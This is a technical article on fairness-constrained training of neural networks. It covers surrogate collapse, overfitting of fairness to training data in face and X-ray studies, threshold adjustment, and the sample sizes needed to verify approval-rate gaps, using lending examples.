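Troxell and colleagues generated 32 synthetic datasets of 40,000 people each and trained networks with 15 hidden layers. The layer that enforces the constraint had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of the datasets, depending on the batch sizes. Its median improvement over the other methods was about 8% with training batches of 2,000 and about 20% with small ones. With batches of 2,000, a penalty whose weight was tuned on validation data broke the constraint 11 times. In seven of those cases the gap was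 about seven times the tolerance or more, and in four it was over fifteen times. The constraint layer did worse than other methods on six to eight datasets where the outputs also had to stay in a narrow range, possibly because training is harder when few outputs are allowed.

### Running time and tuning

Keeping the constraint seems to add little time to a single run. The overhead was at most 5.2% in tests by Ramirez and colleagues. Bosák and colleagues timed one pass through the training data for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, an image task with 100 classes, and varied the number of constraints.

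| Method | Seconds per pass, 100 constraints | Seconds per pass, 9,900 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.74 | 1.71 |
| Adam with a penalty | 1.79 | 1.84 |
| Switching subgradient | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Penalty-barrier | 2.20 | 2.26 |

The slowest constrained method took about 1.23 times as long as Adam with a penalty, and the number of constraints barely affected the running time. One run with a penalty would be slightly faster than one constrained run, but trying two penalty weights would take longer.

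The constrained methods also needed tuning. Their grids of 100 and 360 settings, with five runs per setting, are far larger than the nine extra runs in the tuning plan for a squared penalty. This comparison exaggerates the difference in tuning needed, because a researcher seeking the best result for a publication searches more widely than a lender has to. On the fairness tasks, a larger share of the penalty-barrier method's settings reached a low loss, but a larger share of the augmented Lagrangian's settings met the constraints. The augmented Lagrangian is therefore the easier of the two to start with for a lender with a fixed limit and little computing power.

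## Does fairness reached in training hold for real decisions and new people?

Fairness reached in training often does not hold for real decisions and new people. Training narrows a gap in scores or losses among people in the training data, but fairness requirements usually concern yes/no decisions about people outside it. Two groups can have the same average score but very different approval rates, and some surrogates, the measures that stand in for decisions during training, make training collapse. A network that fits every training example may also show no gap on the training data and a wide one on new people. Penalties and constraints have both problems. Setting the fairness limit on separate data helps, but confirming that a gap is within five percentage points can take thousands of people from each group.

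### Equal average scores, unequal approval rates

Suppose a lender trains a network until two groups of applicants both have an average score of 0.5. In group 1, 75 of 100 applicants score 0.6 and 25 score 0.2. In group 2, 40 of 100 score 0.8 and 60 score 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 75% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. A squared penalty on the gap in average scores and its gradient are both zero here, so raising the penalty weight changes nothing. A multiplier that is updated using the actual approval rates would keep rising and push group 1's average score below group 2's until the approval rates came within the tolerance.

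Averages of raw outputs are even less reliable. The network converts each raw output r to a score, and r is positive when the score is above 0.5. Suppose each group has 100 members and group 1's average raw output is higher by 0.5. Lowering the output of one defaulter in group 1 from −2 to −52 closes the gap. No decision changes, and the log loss falls slightly because the network was right to refuse that person. By contrast, one person can move a group's average score by at most 0.01, because scores lie between 0 and 1.

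### Surrogates that make training collapse

*Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* (Bendekgey and Sudderth, 2021) proves that some surrogates, the functions g(r) that replace the yes/no decision in the penalty, can make training fail completely. The paper's linear penalty is λ × (average of g(r) in the favoured group − average of g(r) in the other group). With g(r) = r, this penalty has no lower limit.

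Suppose two groups of applicants are the same size, 8% of group 1 and 2% of group 2 have some yes/no feature, and 3% of all applicants have the feature and repaid. Each time the feature's weight falls by 1, the gap in average raw output falls by 0.06 and the penalty falls by 0.06λ. The log loss rises by at most 0.03, because the change worsens predictions only for applicants who have the feature and repaid. If λ is above 0.5, the sum of the log loss and the penalty keeps falling as the weight falls, so training drives the weight towards minus infinity.

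On the Adult income data, a single feature, working in protective services, lowers this limit on λ to about 0.066. Above that limit, log loss becomes very large, but accuracy hardly changes because only 4% of people have that occupation. The approval gap had not reached zero there, so a bisection search for a λ that closes it would have failed. One extreme applicant can do similar harm. On a small synthetic dataset, logistic regression with this penalty was 74% accurate at an approval gap of 0.03. After Bendekgey and Sudderth added one outlier, which the unpenalised model already classified correctly, accuracy at the same gap fell to 53%.

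Deep networks are more prone to this collapse because they learn the features in their last layer, and they can learn one that makes the limit on λ very low. In a large image network trained from scratch to detect smiles in celebrity photos, the raw-output penalty collapsed almost at once, and log loss was about 1,000 times worse than with other surrogates. The collapse was milder in networks that started from pretrained weights. A squared or absolute-value penalty cannot collapse in this way because it never rewards a negative gap, but it still permits the harmless-looking change to one defaulter's output.

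| Surrogate for an approval | Can the total fall without limit? | Results in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output, r | Yes | Collapsed almost at once in the smile task |
| Positive part of r | Yes, at a high enough λ | Collapsed in some runs |
| Score, between 0 and 1 | No | Slightly less accurate on large datasets |
| Log-sigmoid difference | In theory, at a high enough λ | Never collapsed, with excellent results |
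| Log-sigmoid sum | No | Safe, but with a higher log loss |

Bendekgey and Sudderth recommend the last three. For demographic parity, the log-sigmoid difference amounts to reweighting the ordinary log loss. With two groups of equal size and λ = 0.2, defaulters in the favoured group and repayers in the other group get a weight of 1.4, and everyone else gets 0.6. If λ is at most the smaller group's share of the data, no weight is negative, so training cannot collapse.

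The log-sigmoid sum uses the fact that the approval gap equals the share approved in group 1 plus the share refused in group 2, minus 1. For the lender in the first example, that is 0.62 + 0.64 − 1 = 0.26. The method replaces each yes/no quantity with a smooth function that is never smaller, so the resulting surrogate gap is never below the true one. If the surrogate is within the tolerance, the true gap in the training decisions is too. The bound is loose, however, because an applicant with r = 4 (a score of 0.98) counts as 5.8 approvals. This discourages confident predictions even when they are right.

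They advise ignoring the surrogate's value and raising λ until the gap in actual decisions falls within the tolerance, even if the surrogate gap becomes negative.

### When a surrogate leads to the right classifier

*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, from November 2026, takes up a stricter question: when does the minimum of the smooth total make the same decisions as the minimum of the original yes/no problem? For demographic parity, when the model cannot use group membership, the right classifier approves an applicant if

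P(repays) − 0.5 − λ (P(group 1) − share of group 1) > 0

where both probabilities are conditional on the applicant's features. Suppose an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying and an 80% chance of belonging to group 1, which makes up half the population. At λ = 0.2 the left side is 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, and the lender refuses.

For convex surrogates, whether fairness reached in training holds for real decisions depends only on slopes at a raw output of r = 0, where a refusal becomes an approval. The loss must pull repayers up and defaulters down. The fairness surrogate, before weighting, must separate the groups exactly as strongly as the loss separates repayers from defaulters. The pulls must also balance at the right classifier's threshold. The log loss and the raw output satisfy all three conditions. The score's slope at r = 0 is only a quarter of the raw output's, so a weight of λ on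 average scores acts there like a weight of λ/4 on average raw outputs. Tuning λ by measuring decisions corrects for this automatically, but calculating λ in advance does not.

The raw output is exactly right as long as P(repays) − λ (P(group 1) − share of group 1) stays between 0 and 1 for everybody, and it fails when λ is too large for that. If one kind of applicant has a 5% chance of repaying and is 30 percentage points more likely than average to belong to group 1, λ cannot exceed about 0.17.

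One experiment used 150,000 credit records to predict serious delinquency, with the requirement that the classifier detect delinquent borrowers equally often below and above the age of 25. With a support vector machine, a simple classifier, the gap in detection rates on data left out of training fell from 0.127 at λ = 0 to 0.0015 at λ = 0.9, then rose to 0.489 at λ = 2. The loss from wrong decisions barely changed up to about λ = 1.1. With logistic regression, the best weight was about 0.4. The theory assumes that the model can represent any function and that training finds the lowest total of loss and penalty, and neither experiment used a deep network.

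### When a network fits every training example

Many fairness measures compare predictions with correct answers, and a large network can get every training answer right. Suppose its average training losses are 0.002 in group 1 and 0.001 in group 2. The gap g is 0.001, so a penalty of (λ/2)g² with λ = 100 adds only 0.00005 to the loss. The penalty's gradient, λg∇g, is also small, because each person's contribution to ∇g is proportional to the error in that person's score. On new people the losses might be 0.5 and 0.9, a gap of 0.4, but the training penalty is close to zero and no practical increase in λ would make it large enough to reduce that gap.

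The same thing happens with equal opportunity and equalised odds, since a perfect predictor has neither gap. But a network that fits every answer in the first lender example still has a demographic parity gap of 0.20, so that penalty stays active. The network can close the gap by changing its scores for particular applicants it has memorised, though this may hardly affect the scores of new applicants.

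Bosák and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 9,900 constraints, which together keep the average losses of any two classes within 0.1 of each other. Ordinary training with Adam met this limit without any constraint and reached a loss of 0.000. The team's penalty-barrier method reached 0.001. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian and the switching subgradient method also met the limit but learned almost nothing. They ended at losses of 4.577 and 4.587, close to the 4.605 of a model that gives every class the same probability. The researchers used all the images for training, so the experiment cannot show how the classes would compare on new images.

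### Tests on faces and X-rays

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested whether fairness penalties carry over to new data in networks much larger than those of earlier fairness studies. One task was face recognition, with over 185,000 training photos of 9,177 celebrities and 9,177 test photos of 1,000 other people. The penalty was the absolute difference in average loss between men and women. The table gives men's accuracy minus women's, in percentage points.

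| Network | Penalty weight | Men's training accuracy | Training gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0 | 97.7% | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 79.7% | −0.5 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 32.8% | −1.3 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 0 | 99.3% | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.5 | 90.0% | −1.3 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 1 | 46.0% | −1.6 | 3.4 |

The penalty reversed the training gap and greatly reduced training accuracy, but it removed only a fraction of the test gap. The penalty had not vanished here, so this is a different kind of overfitting, in which the network meets the fairness requirement on the training photos but treats other faces much as it did before.

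Another experiment tested new photos and new people separately. Cherepanova and colleagues trained ResNet-152 to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin. On new photos of people in the training set, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On photos of people not in the training set, it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points. A lender that validates a model on later applications from its existing customers could similarly miss unfairness to new customers.

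Their other task was to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, using 223,413 images, a fifth of them for validation. They measured the gap between men and women in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Without a penalty, the average gap was 0.002 in training and 0.047 on the test set. With an equalised odds penalty, the training gap was also 0.002, but the test gap was 0.087. The test gap was 0.076 with a penalty on approval rates and 0.028 with a penalty on the loss gap.

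The X-ray evidence is weak because the test set had only 234 images. If 25 of its roughly 105 women had a given condition, an AUC of 0.8 for them would have a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than most of the differences between these results. On the validation set of nearly 45,000 images, the gap was 0.007 without a penalty and between 0.005 and 0.011 with one. There was little unfairness to remove, and the penalties made little difference.

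For one condition, the loss-gap penalty cut the test gap between the sexes from 0.088 to 0.016 but widened the gaps between age groups, which it did not cover.

These results come from 2021, and the networks are small by current standards. They also do not show that every penalty fails on new data. Bendekgey and Sudderth found useful trade-offs between fairness and accuracy on test data for their penalised networks, which included one for photos and the language model BERT for reviews.

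### Setting the limit on separate data

Computing the penalty on people whom the ordinary loss does not use mostly failed to reduce the test gap when Cherepanova and colleagues tried it. With the three penalties, the X-ray test gap was 0.054, 0.062 and 0.091, compared with 0.047 without a penalty. In face recognition with ResNet-18, the test gap fell from 4.8 to 4.3 points at a penalty weight of 0.5 but rose to 6.0 at a weight of 1. The penalty still trains the network's millions of weights on these separate people, so the network can memorise them too.

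In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) kept the two-player game in which the network's actual decisions determine the multipliers. They took those decisions from a separate validation set and trained the network's weights only on the training set.

With one constraint, the validation set can affect the network only through the weight of that constraint relative to the loss. For their proof, Cotter and colleagues round the multipliers, which set this weight, to a finite list. They train one network for each entry without the validation set, then use the validation set only to choose among these networks. Because the list is short, this choice leaves little room for overfitting to the validation set.

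Their bound on the difference between the constraint violation on validation data and the true violation therefore does not depend on the size of the network. For one constraint on a quantity between 0 and 1, with 5,000 people in the validation data and an optimisation accuracy of 0.01, the bound is about 0.033 at 95% confidence. For an approval gap between two equal groups, it is about four times as large, because each approval is weighted in proportion to one over its group's share. The guarantee that the final model nearly meets the constraint still assumes near-perfect training in every round.

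A simulated test used 1,000 examples with 1,000 features, split equally into training, validation and test sets, and required the model to detect at least 97% of positive cases. It compared using separate data to fit the model and to enforce the requirement with using the combined training and validation sets for both. Over ten random splits, using separate data consistently came closer to meeting the requirement on the test set, with slightly lower accuracy. The advantage was largest for the biggest network, which had 100 hidden neurons, and smaller for a linear model.

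Adjusting the penalty's multiplier on separate validation data does little once the network fits every training example. The multiplier rises when the validation gap is too wide, but it multiplies a gradient computed on the training set, which is by then close to zero. The engineer also has to keep the network from fitting the training set perfectly, for example with weight decay, which penalises large weights, or by ending training early. If training stops when the group losses are 0.30 and 0.45, a squared penalty with λ = 10 pushes on the gap with strength 1.5. At losses of 0.002 and 0.001, the strength is 0.01. The engineer can choose when to stop by comparing saved copies of the network on validation data.

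Ordinary amounts of regularisation may not be enough, since the face networks in the experiments by Cherepanova and colleagues already used weight decay and randomly mirrored photos. Giving 30% of the men's training photos the wrong identity worked better, reducing ResNet-18's test gap from 4.6 to 3.0 points and raising women's accuracy from 88.6% to 89.4%. On the X-rays, wrong labels gave erratic results and lowered performance.

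### Adjusting thresholds after training

A lender can also leave the network alone and adjust its decision thresholds. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5, the approval rates on separate data are 62% for group 1 and 36% for group 2. The lender raises group 1's threshold and lowers group 2's until both rates are 49%. Only the two thresholds are fitted to the separate data, so they can hardly overfit, even if the network memorised its training set. Cotter and colleagues trace their approach to a 2017 method by Woodworth and colleagues, which trains a complicated model on one dataset and fits a simple correction for equalised odds on another.

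Bendekgey and Sudderth object that the lender must know each applicant's group at the time of the decision, and that two applicants with identical records can receive different answers because they belong to different groups, which is illegal in some fields. The lender could estimate the group from the other features instead of asking for it, but Bendekgey and Sudderth see little moral difference, and the one such method they discuss often fails to remove large gaps.

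### How many people a check needs

Whatever the training method, the lender has to check the result on a sample. Suppose it measures approvals for 200 new people from each group, and both rates are near 30%. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.3 × 0.7/200 + 0.3 × 0.7/200) = 0.046

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 9 points. Even a measured gap of exactly zero is then compatible with a true gap of 9 points in either direction, so this sample cannot confirm a tolerance of 5.

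The measured gap can mislead in either direction. A perfectly fair model would show a gap above 5 points in about 28% of such samples. A model that approves 35% of one group and 25% of the other would appear to be within the 5-point tolerance in about 14% of them.

| People per group | 95% margin, in points | Largest measured gap that confirms a 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.0 | None |
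| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 4,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

A measured gap also varies around the true one, so a model's true gap needs to be somewhat below the tolerance. If the true gap is 3 points, a sample of 4,000 per group confirms that the model meets the tolerance only about half the time. Raising that to 90% takes about 11,000 per group.

The smaller group limits how precisely the gap can be measured, as in mini-batches. With 10,000 people from group 1 and 200 from group 2, the margin of error is still 6.4 points. Equal opportunity widens the margin because it compares only people who repay. If samples of 200 people from each group include 120 repayers from group 1 and 80 from group 2, with true positive rates of 90% and 75%, the margin is about 11 points.

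In the credit experiment in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, only about 217 of the 150,000 records were for delinquent borrowers under 25. At the detection rate the model had without a penalty, about 36% of delinquent borrowers, the margin of error on the gap was about 6.5 points. The original gap of 12.7 points was clearly real, but the true gap at the best penalty weight could easily be several points, rather than the reported 0.15.

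When a model is tested on many groups, the largest measured gap is usually an overestimate. If the true approval rate were exactly 30% in each of 18 groups, and 200 people from each were tested, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 12 points on average. A lender that cannot collect a large test sample can keep measuring after deployment. If it decides on 1,000 applicants from each group every month, the margin of error for the gap between two groups falls to 2 points after four months, as long as the model and the mix of applicants stay the same.
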